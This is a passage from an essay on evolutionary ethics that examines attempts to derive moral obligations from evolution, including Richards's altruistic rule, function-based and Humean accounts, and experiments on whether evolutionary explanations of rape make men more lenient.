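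Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, takes as his epigraph a sentence he had published with Wilson in 1985, which says that ethics is an illusion that natural selection put in place "to make us good cooperators". The word "illusion" goes beyond the hypothesis that biologists can test, which is that selection favoured people who felt bound by moral demands regardless of what they wanted. That hypothesis doesn't imply that the demands are unreal. Anyone who calls the feeling an illusion, or says that our genes deceive us, has added that conclusion. The biologist Francisco Ayala offers an alternative to the selection hypothesis. He holds that morality was not useful in itself but arose as a by-product of intelligence, once people could foresee and evaluate the results of their actions.

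Ruse and Wilson did not want people to give up morality. They expected moral feelings to keep their power even among people who understood their origins, and they hoped that understanding would lead to "sounder and more enduring" agreements. But an agreement can endure for centuries and still be unjust, so they need a moral standard to judge which agreements are better. When they explain what would make a code better, they mention declining bigotry and the danger of policies that feed one generation well and starve the next ten. These are good aims, but Ruse and Wilson did not learn from epigenetic rules that bigotry and starvation are bad. They also concede that explaining a feeling does not automatically make it an ethical guide, which puts them closer to Hume's law than their attack on the "absolute" distinction between "is" and "ought" suggests.

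### Kitcher's four projects

Kitcher thought that Wilson and his collaborators had run together four projects, and that their plausible claims about some of them lent credit to the others. Biologists might try to:

1. explain how people came to have moral concepts and make moral judgements;
2. discover facts that lead to new moral conclusions when combined with principles we already accept;
3. settle what morality is, including whether it is objective;
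4. find new fundamental moral principles.

Kitcher accepted the first two as legitimate. The work on childhood and incest belongs to the first, and whether it succeeds depends on the evidence. Wilson's warning about large families belongs to the second, since it combines a claim about population with the principle that we should not ruin the environment for future generations.

The third project might use biological evidence, but that evidence won't settle the matter alone, as the comparison with arithmetic shows. The fourth project, which made Wilson's proposal exciting, fails because each of his three values relies on something that he and his readers already cared about. The duty to preserve the gene pool, for example, does not follow from the way genes are mixed.

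### What a workable ethics has to know

*E. O. Wilson as Moralist* (Pope, 2001) suggests a more charitable reading of the three values, in which Wilson could deny having derived them from nature alone. On this reading, he assumed that we want to survive and argued that, if we do, we should protect human diversity and human rights. He thought the assumption needed no defense because everyone wants security and happiness. The argument then has the same form as the advice to take the Number 4 train, and its factual claims can be tested. Pope objects that a goal is not legitimate just because people have it. Spencer and T. H. Huxley had also relied on universal agreement. It is also unclear who "we" are, because a ruling class may be better able to survive by denying other people their rights.

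Wilson's best defence does not depend on the three values. At the end of his 1979 lecture, he said that he did not see how we could hope to create an enduring, universal morality without scientific knowledge of human nature. He was claiming that this knowledge is necessary, not that it is sufficient, and that is hard to disagree with. A moral code that ignores what people want will be hard to enforce and may collapse. Wilson thought, for instance, that quotas and a special system of education could bring equal numbers of men and women into every profession, but with some loss of personal freedom. He may have misjudged the loss. If there is one, people who favour the policy need to know about it, and they can still decide that equality is worth it.

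Singer largely agreed. He wanted people to give equal weight to everyone's interests, but he accepted that a society's practical rules must allow for people caring most about themselves, their children and their neighbours. A rule that parents should look after their own children may do more for children in general than a rule that everyone should look after all children equally.

Such an ethics mostly requires knowledge of people's present desires, which can come from many sources besides evolutionary theory. A Chinese family thinking of raising a girl alongside her future husband had good reason to find out how such marriages usually went, and could have done so by asking the neighbours. An evolutionary hypothesis might have led a researcher to ask the same question sooner, but the answer would have affected what the family ought to do only if they cared about the couple's happiness.

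## Attempts to derive obligations from evolution without a fallacy

Wilson never explained how facts about genes could produce a duty. Several later writers, who knew the standard objections well, have tried to. Some treat the missing moral premise as a rule of reasoning that evolution gave us. Others argue that evolved traits have purposes, which supply a standard for doing well. Followers of Hume hold that values come from our evolved desires, so there is no gap between facts and values.

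### Richards's rule of inference

Robert Richards (1986), in *Justification Through Biological Faith*, replied to five critics of a theory that he had published the same year. He asks readers to grant a hypothesis about human evolution. Selection among relatives and among competing groups left us disposed to care about the welfare of our community, to help people in distress even at a cost to ourselves, and to approve of others who do so. He leaves it to biologists to find out whether this is true. His own claim is that if it is true, we can derive moral obligations from it without a fallacy. He offers three justifications:

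1. Evolution has given us a rule of practical reasoning. From "this action enhances the community good", we may conclude "I ought to do it".
2. We have evolved to be moral creatures, so we ought to act altruistically. The rule here is that if something is fundamentally of a certain kind, it ought to act accordingly.
3. The evolutionary account makes the classic justifications in moral philosophy effective.

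His example of the practical rule is someone who sees a child drowning. With its steps written out, the reasoning is:

1. A child is drowning.
2. Trying to save this child would enhance the community good.
3. So I ought to try to save this child.

A critic would ask for a bridge premise, such as "I ought to do whatever enhances the community good". Richards replies that the argument is already complete, because the altruistic rule lets us infer the third line from the second. He compares this rule with modus ponens, which we use to infer B from "A" and "if A, then B" without listing it as a premise.

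He is right that we cannot turn every rule into a premise, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895. If we add modus ponens as a premise, we need another rule to draw a conclusion from that premise, and if we add that rule too, we need yet another. All reasoning relies on some rules that people follow without stating them.

But we could turn any bridge premise into a rule. Someone who thinks male aggression is acceptable because it helped our ancestors reproduce could adopt the rule "From 'this helped our ancestors reproduce', conclude 'this is acceptable'". If adopting a rule were enough to justify a conclusion, no argument would ever lack a premise. So we still need a reason to trust one rule over another. Richards's reason is that we evolved to use the altruistic rule, but we may also have evolved to reason badly in some ways. Many gamblers expect tails after a run of heads, and that expectation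 would be mistaken even if natural selection had given it to us.

The philosopher William Hughes objected to the comparison with logic because no rational people dispute the basic principles of logic, while many dispute basic moral principles. Richards answered that, on his hypothesis, people do accept the basic principle of altruism, and that even scientists can fail to recognise a sound rule of logic. He cited a 1983 study by Kern, Mirels and Hinshaw, which tested psychologists, biologists and physicists with no formal training in logic. Eleven per cent failed to recognise modus ponens as valid, and almost 60 per cent failed to recognise modus tollens, the inference from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A".

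These figures show that people can be rational and still reject a sound rule. They also suggest that a rule's soundness does not depend on how people reason. Modus tollens, for example, is valid whether or not scientists recognise it. By Russell's theorem, the altruistic rule is not logically valid if "the community good" is a purely descriptive phrase.

Another of Richards's examples, an Inca priest who sacrifices a virgin every year for the sake of the community, shows why the rule needs a defence. Richards thinks the priest may be a good man, because he acts from concern for his people, although he is wrong about what helps them. That seems fair as a judgement of his character. But suppose the sacrifice does help, by holding the community together and preventing a civil war. The rule then lets the priest conclude that he ought to kill the virgin. Many of us would reject that conclusion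 even if we agreed that evolution had given us the rule.

Hughes also asked what "good" means in "the community good". If it means whatever a society's traditions count as good, people need only conform, and people from different traditions will reach conflicting conclusions. Richards replied that evolution supplies only the urge to protect the community, while culture and reason determine who belongs to it and what would help them. In the dispute about abortion, one side counts the fetus as a member of the community and the other does not. Richards thinks both sides may act from altruism, and he counts it as an advantage of his theory that we need not call either immoral.

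But the moral question is often who belongs to the community whose good matters. A slave-owning society may sincerely exclude slaves from it. Richards says that tradition and reason have taught us to see skin colour, religion and nationality as superficial, and common humanity as deep. Biologists can confirm that slaves and masters are much alike, but we still need a moral premise about what makes someone a member before we can conclude that the slaves' welfare counts.

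Hughes raises a different difficulty with the case of a wife whose husband treats her as a slave. Richards thinks that she acts morally if she leaves to protect the rights of an abused member of the community, who happens to be herself, but that her leaving is neither moral nor immoral if she has simply tired of being a slave. Many people would say that her wish to be free is itself a good moral reason to go. Richards cannot agree, because his test of a moral act is concern for the community's welfare.

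### Which evolved impulses count as moral

The philosopher Alan Gewirth, who thought that reason alone could establish basic rights, objected that evolution also explains immoral acts. If natural selection gave us both sympathy and murderous impulses, then pointing to natural selection does not explain why someone acted morally. Richards answered that different selection pressures produced the two. In his account, a moral act comes from an altruistic motive, a belief about what helps the community, and an intention to act on that motive in light of that belief. He wrote that these causes "logically cannot" produce an immoral act.

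This works as an answer about causes. But when Richards says "logically cannot", he is relying on his definition of a moral act, which requires that the agent be motivated by the community's welfare and intend to act on that motive. We may also have evolved a rule of revenge, such as "From 'he insulted my family', conclude 'I ought to hurt him'". Natural selection would then have produced both rules, so Richards has to choose between them on some other ground, and the obvious one is that helping people is better than taking revenge.

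Richards makes the same choice when he argues from what humans fundamentally are. Gewirth saw a contradiction in calling humans moral creatures, since they also act immorally. Richards replied that he meant only that humans have the capacity to act morally, just as Aristotle could call humans rational animals and still accuse someone of a logical blunder. But humans have many capacities, and Richards also mentions "man the warrior". If humans are fundamentally warriors, his rule implies that they ought to fight.

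Even if only one capacity were fundamental, the rule would still need support. Teehan and diCarlo (2004), in *On the Naturalistic Fallacy*, criticise Immanuel Kant for a similar step. As they read him, he derived a duty to follow reason from our essential nature as rational beings. They point out that we can still ask why we ought to fulfil our nature.

A later objection is that Richards's "ought" only expresses a prediction, as in "The kettle has been on for ten minutes, so the water ought to be boiling by now." If humans evolved to help, then a passer-by ought, in this sense, to try to rescue a drowning child. If he walks on, the prediction has failed, but that does not show he did anything wrong. To show that, we must first decide which of the behaviours biologists predict people morally ought to perform. According to this objection, Richards decides this by appealing to cultural conventions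 and common moral opinion.

He certainly means more than a prediction. In his reply to Gewirth, he distinguishes a causal explanation of an act from a moral defence of it, in which we argue that the agent acted virtuously because they acted for the community's welfare. But this defence succeeds only if acting for the community's welfare is virtuous, which is a normative claim.

Richards is more persuasive on how philosophers justify their most basic principles. Gewirth held that moral rules are binding because they are consistent and apply to everyone. Richards asks why those qualities should make a rule moral, and thinks Gewirth has no good answer. In Richards's view, philosophers defend any basic framework, even modern logic, by showing that it fits what they already take to be well confirmed. We could defend the altruistic rule in the same way, by showing that it supports judgements we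 are sure of, such as that massacres are wrong. This method is respectable, and nobody has a much better one, but it starts from the judgement that massacres are wrong. If it started only from the fact that people condemn massacres, it would support only a conclusion about people's opinions.

His theory gives him little to say to someone who feels no concern for the community. He imagines people who have lost all altruism and who call "if it feels good, do it" their highest moral principle. He says they would be moral in name only. He may be right, but they could stop calling themselves moral and act as before. He also doubts that argument alone would move them. We may conclude that a beggar at the door needs help and be as unmoved as by the last line of a mathematical proof, unless his plight awakens our social instincts. This is plausible as psychology, but it does not settle whether a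 person without those instincts still ought to help.

### Purposes fixed by selection

One might call such a person defective, as we would call a heart defective if it could not pump. On a common account, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts persisted because they pumped blood, not because they made a thumping noise, so their function is to pump. A particular heart can fail to meet this standard, and we can discover the standard without a moral premise. Some Aristotelian philosophers hope to find a similar standard for human lives.

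William Casebeer argued in *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003) that moral facts are facts about functions and that to live well is to function well. According to *The anti-naturalistic fallacy* (Walter 2006), Casebeer relied on the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of definition and truths of fact. If there is no sharp distinction, we cannot reject an account of goodness merely because it is not true by definition. Larry Arnhart argued in *Darwinian Natural Right* (1998) that the good is the desirable. He listed about twenty desires that he thought natural to human beings, and held that a good life satisfies them as fully as possible over its whole length.

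We can test these views on an evolved function that we condemn. When male langurs kill their rivals' infants, the mothers become fertile again sooner. If selection favoured the behaviour for that reason, then killing infants is a function of the male's disposition, and a male who never does it is like a heart that does not pump. We do not hold langurs to moral standards, so suppose that men had evolved a disposition to neglect their stepchildren, because it left more food for their own children. (This case is invented.) One could then argue:

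1. The function of this disposition is to keep food from other men's children.
2. A man lives well when his dispositions perform their functions.
3. So a man lives well, in this respect, when he keeps food from his stepchildren.

If we replace "function" with its definition, the second line becomes "a man lives well when his dispositions have the effects that led selection to favour them". Few people would accept this. Most of us would say that a man was better if the disposition failed to work in him.

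A defender such as Casebeer could reply that we should judge how a whole person functions and not one disposition. A man who neglects a stepchild may ruin his marriage and lose his neighbours' trust. This will often be true, but in a village where every stepfather does the same, neglect may not harm the man in these ways, even though the child is just as hungry.

Arnhart has a similar problem with war, which he lists as a natural desire. He can say that sensible people restrain this desire for the sake of other desires, such as the desire for friendship. But a conquering people may satisfy its natural desires more fully by taking its neighbours' land. To object to the conquest, we have to count the neighbours' desires too, and no list of the conquerors' desires gives us a reason to do so.

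In a 1984 article that Teehan and diCarlo examine in detail, the philosopher Michael Levin called homosexuality a misuse of bodily parts. He tried to avoid the usual objection to arguments from function by appealing to happiness. He argued that evolution made it rewarding to use our organs for what they are for, so people who use them otherwise are likely to be unhappy. Teehan and diCarlo allow that we might have reason to avoid what makes us unhappy. But if someone finds the supposedly natural use of an organ unrewarding, the same principle gives that person reason to avoid it. They also note that Levin did not expect celibate priests to be unhappy in the same way, although priests do not use the organs for that purpose either. If happiness is the standard, an organ's function is at best indirect evidence of what will make someone happy, and asking the person usually provides better evidence.

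Calling a person without sympathy defective therefore gives that person no reason to change. It means only that a trait lacks the effect that selection favoured, and a kind stepfather is defective in the same sense. Arnhart seems to have accepted much of this. He treated psychopaths as moral strangers who lack the desires on which moral obligation depends, and he thought other people have to protect themselves from them.

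### Ethics as a social technology

Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, defends a theory of ethics as a social technology whose original function was to remedy the failures of altruism that troubled early human groups. He derives functions from problems rather than from natural selection, so a disposition to neglect children does not become part of the purpose of ethics just by spreading, and the case of the stepfather is no objection to his theory.

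Chrys Mantzavinos called this notion of function "crypto-normative", meaning that it conceals a value. Kitcher replies that the tensions in early groups would have frustrated almost any human being, whatever that person wanted. He grants that a few people might not have minded, but says they would have been abnormal, as colour-blind people are. He thinks we can establish this by ordinary observation, much as we know that normal humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes.

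This is a good answer if a problem is simply something that frustrates what nearly everyone wants. But a problem can have several solutions. Allen Buchanan thought that Kitcher had confused two functions, preventing the social harm that failures of altruism cause and remedying the failures themselves. A feared chief might keep the peace without making anyone care more about others. Kitcher replies that social tension is only a symptom, and that people had to treat the underlying cause, their limited altruism. He adds that members of a small band all needed one another, so they could not solve their problem while ignoring anyone's wishes.

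That may be true of small bands, but a ruler with an army can ignore the wishes of many people. Kitcher agrees that inequality increased as societies grew, and thinks we can see this as a distortion of the ethical project. But calling a change a distortion assumes a standard, and the original function of a technology need not be the right standard. For example, the inventors of bubble wrap meant it to be wallpaper, but using it as packaging is not a distortion.

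Kitcher accepts that ethics has acquired further functions and that these can conflict. For example, rules that make people loyal to their own group may also make them hostile to outsiders. He thinks no expert can determine how much weight each function deserves, so the community has to decide. He believes this conversation should now involve all of humanity, including our descendants, because people's actions have effects worldwide. He acknowledges that this is a moral proposal and says he cannot fully justify it until other people have considered and endorsed it.

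He also rejects the question of how he gets an "ought" from an "is", because he thinks it assumes that people start with facts alone and then try to infer duties from them. We grow up with a mixture of factual beliefs and moral commitments, which we revise as we learn more, so he thinks we should ask how to revise it well. He compares this with the way chemists gave up the phlogiston theory over two decades. They had good reasons, although he can give no formal account of them. Similarly, someone who learns how ethics began might reasonably come to see conflicts across the world as failures of altruism on a larger scale.

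Kitcher's argument is consistent with Hume's law because its premises include moral commitments, so it can persuade only people who share some of them. He argues against those who think ethics has outgrown its original function that, given what we already know and value, it is more coherent to keep giving that function priority. A tyrant who shares none of these values can agree that he is unusual, as a colour-blind person is, and still see no reason to care.

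### Values as products of evolved desires

Curry follows Hume in holding that our passions set our goals, that we use reason to find the means, and that we project values onto the world much as our visual system projects colours. He argues that natural selection shaped the passions, and that moral values are the goals of those that evolved for cooperation. He does not try to derive our basic values from anything more basic, so a moral argument takes its first premise from a passion. For example, if you want to punish cheats, and Derek cheated, you ought to punish Derek. On this view, the argument is consistent with Hume's law, which requires only that it include an end, and evolution has given us ends.

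Curry uses this to answer Singer, who had pointed out that Wilson never defended the premise that we ought to protect the gene pool. Singer then claimed that no science would ever discover ethical premises in our biological nature. Curry replies, correctly, that Wilson's failure to defend one premise does not show that values come from something other than human passions.

However, an "ought" that depends on a desire is only advice about how to satisfy that desire. "If you want to torment Derek, and Derek is afraid of dogs, you ought to get a dog" follows the same pattern, but nobody would call it a moral obligation. Curry can agree, because he counts a natural passion as moral only if it promotes the common good.

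This test depends on a value judgment if "moral" is meant to guide what people do. A spiteful person could accept the word as a mere label for passions that promote the common good and feel no obligation. If Curry means that we should act on these passions and restrain the others, he is assuming that the common good is worth promoting. Most of us would grant that, though we might disagree about whose good is included, as people do about Richards's "community good".

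Philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard object that explaining our moral feelings does not show whether we ought to act on them. Curry answers that justification has to stop somewhere. In Hume's example, a man exercises to stay healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Some philosophers stop at God's commands, while Humeans stop at the passions. Korsgaard's own view is that a value is justified if we endorse it on reflection. Curry considers this circular, because we would be using our moral sense to approve of our moral sense.

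Curry compares moral goodness to sweetness. We find sugary foods sweet because humans evolved to prefer them. On this account, nothing is sweet independently of human psychology, so it would make no sense to complain that the account does not tell us whether sugar is really sweet. Curry thinks it makes just as little sense to ask whether something we find morally good is really good.

Comparing goodness to sweetness leaves out the part of morality that guides action. Lead acetate is sweet but poisonous. We can agree that it is sweet and still ask whether to eat it, and we answer by considering other things we want, such as staying alive. Similarly, people who ask whether revenge is really good are often asking whether they should keep acting on their desire for it, given everything else they care about. A Humean can make sense of this question by checking one passion against others. Reflection,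 as Korsgaard describes it, is also less circular than Curry suggests if we examine our values a few at a time.

A Humean can point out to a cheat who has no wish to be fair that cheats lose their friends. If the cheat is too powerful for that to matter, the Humean can still condemn him, and other people can try to stop him. Bernard Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. Williams thought we could call the man selfish and brutal, but that he might have no reason to treat her better. People who believe that moral demands apply to everyone, regardless of what they want, will find this unsatisfactory. But Richards and Kitcher have no argument that would give such a man a reason either.

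### Whether the fallacy bars evolutionary ethics

Walter complains that biologists have let philosophers frighten them away from ethics. In his reading, Hume never denied that we can derive "ought" from "is", but asked for an argument and then supplied one by tracing morality to human sentiments. Walter borrows Casebeer's term "antinaturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of treating values as non-natural facts. He grants that many natural facts are irrelevant to morality, but insists that every relevant fact is a natural one.

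Walter may be right about that, but it would not refute Hume's law. He also assumes that anyone who calls goodness non-natural believes in the supernatural, and compares such views to creationism. This is unfair to Moore, who rejected attempts to define goodness in terms of a supernatural reality.

On Walter's account, Hume thought of "oughts" as well-supported generalisations about human psychology. But someone could condemn slavery in a society where nearly everyone approved of it without being mistaken about what people felt. Walter could appeal to the impartial spectator, an imagined observer whom Hume's friend Adam Smith used to explain moral judgement. Walter describes the spectator's feelings as following "the appropriate and natural response" to a situation. Calling a response appropriate evaluates it, which goes beyond a psychologist's record of which responses are common.

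Walter also observes that writers who promise to avoid the naturalistic fallacy go on to draw moral conclusions from biology anyway. Matt Ridley made such a promise, then ended a 1996 book by arguing that Britain should dismantle its welfare state because it encourages people to live at others' expense. Singer accepts the same biological and psychological facts but wants us to extend our concern to people all over the world. Walter thinks both were right to go beyond the facts but should stop pretending they hadn't. He is right that they should be open about it. But since they reach opposite conclusions from the same biology, each must also be relying on something else. Part of this may be a factual disagreement about what welfare payments do to people, which research could help to settle, and part is probably a disagreement about how much we owe to strangers.

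Teehan and diCarlo use the fallacy against a rival of evolutionary ethics. Gould, one of Wilson's critics in 1975, later argued that science deals with facts and religion with values. Teehan and diCarlo reply that if we cannot derive values from facts about nature, we cannot derive them from facts about God or ultimate reality either. "God made us for this purpose, so we ought to pursue it" needs a bridge premise as much as "natural selection made us for this purpose, so we ought to pursue it" does. This is a good reply to Gould because it removes religion's special authority over values, but it does not give that authority to biology.

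Teehan and diCarlo take their own view from the philosopher John Dewey. They hold that a value is a relation between creatures with interests and the things that satisfy or frustrate those interests. A moral problem arises when people's interests clash with their circumstances, and calling an action good means judging that it will resolve the problem. They consider it confused to say "this resolves the problem, but is it good?" unless the speaker is asking whether it truly does resolve it. Research on evolution can help with moral problems by showing how our emotions and thinking work.

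Suppose a town is close to riot because most of its people hate a small minority, and expelling the minority would end the unrest for good. Teehan and diCarlo would ask whether this solution frustrates "other significant interests". It does if the minority's interests are significant, but the majority may deny that they are. A biologist could show the majority that the people they want to expel feel fear and grief just as they do, and some might change their minds. The rest might accept everything the biologist said and still reject the moral premise that other people's fear and grief matter.

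## Whether evolutionary explanations change readers' moral judgements

People more often read in a newspaper or a popular book that some behaviour evolved, and draw their own moral conclusion, than come across an argument from evolution to morals with its premises stated. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain human mental traits as adaptations to ancestral conditions, often try to prevent this by stating that their findings imply no approval, as E. O. Wilson did in 1975. Such a disclaimer can be correct but insufficient, because the writer may go on to give advice that depends on unstated values, or readers may draw the moral conclusion anyway.

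### The disclaimer in *A Natural History of Rape*

The biologist Randy Thornhill and the anthropologist Craig Palmer published *A Natural History of Rape* in 2000. Biologists had already argued for years over whether to use the word "rape" for animals. The book considers two hypotheses about rape in humans. Thornhill favoured the hypothesis that men have adaptations for rape itself because men who raped left more offspring in some ancestral conditions. Palmer thought it more likely that rape is a by-product of traits that spread for other reasons, such as a desire for many partners and a readiness to use force.

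They told readers that neither hypothesis would make rape good or excusable, and that anyone who thought otherwise was committing the naturalistic fallacy. Their logic was right, since a claim about past fitness does not imply that anything is permissible today.

Whether rape is an adaptation is a separate question. The psychologists David Buss and David Schmitt later defended Thornhill and Palmer's right to propose both hypotheses. But they agreed with the anthropologist Donald Symons, who had concluded in 1979 that the evidence was not "even close to sufficient" to show that rape is an adaptation, and they thought his conclusion still held.

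Thornhill and Palmer also wanted to prevent rape. They proposed a course for young men, perhaps as a condition of getting a driving licence, that would explain how their sexual impulses had evolved and teach them to restrain those impulses. Young women would learn what might put them at risk, including some ways of dressing. The case for the men's course is roughly this:

1. Natural selection left men with dispositions that make some of them more likely to rape.
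2. Young men who understand these dispositions will be better able to restrain them.
3. We ought to reduce rape.
4. So we ought to teach young men about these dispositions.

The third line is a moral premise that hardly anyone would dispute. The argument also assumes that no other use of the same time and money would prevent more rapes. Most of the doubt is about the second line, a factual claim that someone could test by running the course.

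The advice to women raises a harder moral question, which is who ought to bear the burden of preventing a crime. Suppose that women who stay at home after dark run a lower risk. A curfew for men would lower the risk too, and the figures can't settle which sex should stay at home. Thornhill and Palmer offered advice to both sexes, and one can tell people about a risk without saying that they have a duty to avoid it. But anyone who holds a woman partly responsible for ignoring the advice has added a premise about who should bear the burden. Thornhill and Palmer's disclaimer does not cover that premise, because in it they reject only the inference from "evolved" to "acceptable".

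### Using the fallacy to end a discussion

In 2003 the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who is no relation to E. O. Wilson, argued with Eric Dietrich and Anne Clark that evolutionary psychologists misunderstand the naturalistic fallacy and use it to forestall legitimate ethical discussion. The misuse depends on a step like this:

1. No moral conclusion follows from facts alone.
2. So the facts about how a behaviour evolved have no moral implications.

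The second line does not follow from the first, because facts can matter when combined with moral premises, as in the example of the crabs that feel pain. For example, someone might reasonably ask whether judges should change their sentences if men turned out to have less control over aggression than we had thought. A researcher who replies "that's the naturalistic fallacy" has not answered the question.

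Wilson, Dietrich and Clark wanted a constructive discussion of ethics that would not impede research. They thought the key was showing that natural selection can produce ethical as well as unethical behaviour. This would correct the impression that only our vices are natural. But someone still has to decide which behaviour is ethical before asking how it evolved.

Buss and Schmitt wrote that rape is "illegal, immoral, and terribly destructive to women", whatever its ultimate causes turn out to be, and complained that critics who accuse them of condoning it keep committing the naturalistic fallacy. A blog post, *Everyone expects the naturalistic fallacy* (2012), replies that feminist critics oppose rape because it harms people, not because they think it unnatural, so evidence that it was natural would not change their objection. According to the post, they worry that other people do argue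 from nature, especially in politics, and will use the research to do so.

This is a good reply, because predicting that others will commit a fallacy is not the same as committing it. But the post also argues that poor research on rape helps rape to continue, and that it is therefore no fallacy to say that the researchers are supporting rape. "Supporting" can mean helping something to continue or approving of it. Even if bad research does help rape to continue, that doesn't show that Buss and Schmitt approve of rape, and they deny that they do.

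Buss and Schmitt make a moral claim of their own when they say that discarding either hypothesis too early would be a "gross disservice" to victims. They assume that knowing the evolutionary causes of rape would help to prevent it. If it would, we have the same reason to study every other likely cause. *Everyone expects the naturalistic fallacy* points out that Buss and Schmitt's list of the main contenders leaves out cultural explanations, such as a society's general level of violence or how much political power its women have.

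### The moralistic fallacy

Scientists who feel that critics have rejected their work on political grounds sometimes accuse them of the moralistic fallacy, which means denying a fact because it would be unwelcome. The microbiologist Bernard Davis named it in 1978. One version is closely related to the appeal to nature, because "whatever is natural is good" is logically equivalent to "whatever is bad is not natural". A critic who says that rape is terrible and therefore cannot have evolved relies on the same premise as a man who says that his aggression evolved and is therefore acceptable.

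Another version is to reject a hypothesis because believing it would have bad consequences. Someone might reason, for example, that a hypothesis is false because some men would treat women worse if people believed it. That prediction may be correct, but it is not evidence about what happened to our ancestors.

People's moral attitudes seem to affect which explanations of behaviour they accept. In *Asymmetrical genetic attributions for prosocial versus antisocial behaviour*, participants consistently rated bad behaviour as less genetically influenced than good behaviour, whether the researchers gave them a genetic explanation or told them that such an explanation was wrong. Statistical analysis suggested that they may have done this because they wanted to hold wrongdoers responsible. PsyPost's *New study unpacks why society reacts negatively to male favoring research* describes an experiment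 in which both men and women reacted less positively to research purporting to show that men are more intelligent than to research suggesting that women are. This result is weaker evidence of a fallacy, because people can dislike a finding and still believe it.

Scientists can fairly accuse critics of the fallacy when those critics call a claim false only because its truth would be unwelcome, but not when they dispute the evidence, even if they also have political objections. The sociologist Michael Kimmel called Thornhill and Palmer's book bad science, bad history and bad politics. He would be guilty of the fallacy only if he had judged the science bad because of the politics.

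The charge also does not apply to a critic who asks for stronger evidence than usual because a mistake would do serious harm. We expect more tests of a new drug than of a new shampoo for the same reason. Such a critic is making a value judgement about how much evidence is enough, not claiming that the hypothesis is false. Buss and Schmitt remarked that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is a fair answer to someone who says the hypothesis has been refuted, but not to someone who says the evidence is too weak to justify teaching it to teenagers.

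### Approval and blame

A reader who learns that a behaviour evolved might conclude that it is acceptable, or that people who do it are less to blame. These conclusions are independent. If a sleepwalker hits his wife, we don't think hitting her was acceptable, but we don't blame him either.

They also need different bridge premises, as in the argument about male aggression. The premise that people are less to blame for what they cannot help has to be combined with evidence about self-control, which an account of why a desire evolved doesn't provide. Hunger evolved, for example, but people can still wait for their guests to sit down before eating, and that ability presumably evolved too.

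Readers may nevertheless treat a biological cause as evidence that a person had no control. *Do Scientific Theories Affect Men's Evaluations of Sex Crimes?* (Dar-Nimrod, Heine and colleagues, 2011) describes research in which John Monterosso and colleagues asked people to judge crimes such as murder. Some offenders had an inherited biological condition and others had a history of abuse. People thought the abused offenders had acted more voluntarily, blamed them more and wanted harsher punishments for them. This difference is hard to justify without evidence that the inherited condition limited self-control more, because the offenders chose neither the abuse nor their genes.

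Genetic evidence may have had a similar effect in two cases before the California Supreme Court. Two lawyers had embezzled money from clients, and both blamed alcohol abuse. One also cited evidence of a genetic predisposition to alcoholism. The court let that lawyer go on practising and disbarred the other. Two cases can't establish that the genetic evidence made the difference, but Dar-Nimrod and colleagues suggest why it might. They think many people treat genes as a hidden essence that determines what someone is and will do.

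### Men's judgements of sex crimes

Critics had said that evolutionary psychology gives men a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Dar-Nimrod and colleagues tested this in two experiments at the University of British Columbia. In the first, men took what looked like a reading comprehension test. One group read an article that attributed men's greater interest in casual sex to the different reproductive interests of ancestral men and women, another read that it came from men's greater power in society, and a control group read about obesity in pets. The participants then set bail for a man caught by police trying to pay for sex. They also set bail for a shoplifter, so that the researchers could adjust for how severe each participant was in general. Fifty-six men remained after the researchers excluded two who scored no better than chance on the comprehension questions.

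In the second experiment, 67 men read an evolutionary explanation of rape, a social explanation of rape, or an article about relations between the sexes in old age. They then read about Thomas, who forced himself on a woman during a date although she protested and tried to stop him. They rated how much control men have over their sexual urges, evaluated Thomas's behaviour, and chose a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

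| Measure | Evolutionary article | Social article | Control article | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail (Canadian dollars) | 301 | 462 | 267 | 13% |
| Men's control over their urges | 4.21 | 5.36 | 4.60 | 18% |
| Leniency towards the rapist's behaviour | 3.80 | 3.01 | 3.60 | 11% |
| Prison sentence (cube root of years) | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 17% |

(The last column gives the share of the differences among the men that the choice of article accounts for. The researchers analysed cube roots because the spread of sentences differed greatly between the groups.)

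The men who read the social article made significantly harsher judgements than both other groups and thought men had significantly more control, on every measure. The men who read the evolutionary article did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure. So the results do not support the claim that reading an evolutionary explanation makes men excuse sex crimes.

The experiments don't rule out an effect either, because the groups were small. Based on the standard errors of the two averages, I estimate that the evolutionary article's true effect on bail could plausibly have been anything from a reduction of about $115 to an increase of about $185. In the second experiment, men who read the evolutionary article rated men's control about 0.4 standard deviations lower than the control group did. That difference could easily be due to chance, but an experiment with about 22 men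 in each group can reliably detect only differences at least about twice that size.

Dar-Nimrod and colleagues suggest that the evolutionary article had no effect because men already assume that such behaviour has a biological basis. They may have picked this up from earlier reading about evolution, in which case one more article would add little even if such articles have an effect over time. Alternatively, the article may not have changed the men's judgement of Thomas because they didn't believe it applied to him. *Asymmetrical genetic attributions* found that people resist genetic explanations of bad behaviour. The men rated the two explanations as about equally scientific, but they could have considered the article scientific and still doubted that it explained what a particular man did.

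It is also unclear why the social article made men harsher. The researchers' explanation is that it led them to think men have more control. Their statistical test only just supported this for the evaluation of Thomas's behaviour, and the result for the sentence was not significant. But the article also said that society treats women as objects and facilitates rape. This is close to a moral criticism, which might have affected the men directly.

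One of the measures, the evaluation score, combined facts and values. It averaged answers to four questions, including how acceptable Thomas's behaviour was and how likely a man was to behave as Thomas did. A man who came to believe that date rape is common would get a more lenient score even if he condemned it as strongly as before. The answers to the four questions were correlated, but the question about acceptability is the relevant one for testing whether readers infer "acceptable" from "evolved".

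The results are also evidence, though only weak evidence, against the course Thornhill and Palmer proposed. If learning about the evolution of rape made men more determined to restrain themselves, one might expect it to make them judge a rapist more severely, and it did not. The evidence is weak because reading one article is very different from taking a course, and judging Thomas is different from controlling oneself.

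### Killing insects and avoiding commitment

In the first study in *Exploring the Effects of the Naturalistic Fallacy* (Ismail, Martens and colleagues, 2012), people who read a genetic explanation of why humans kill bugs considered the killing more morally acceptable than people who read that humans learn to do it. Those who read the genetic explanation did not reliably kill more bugs.

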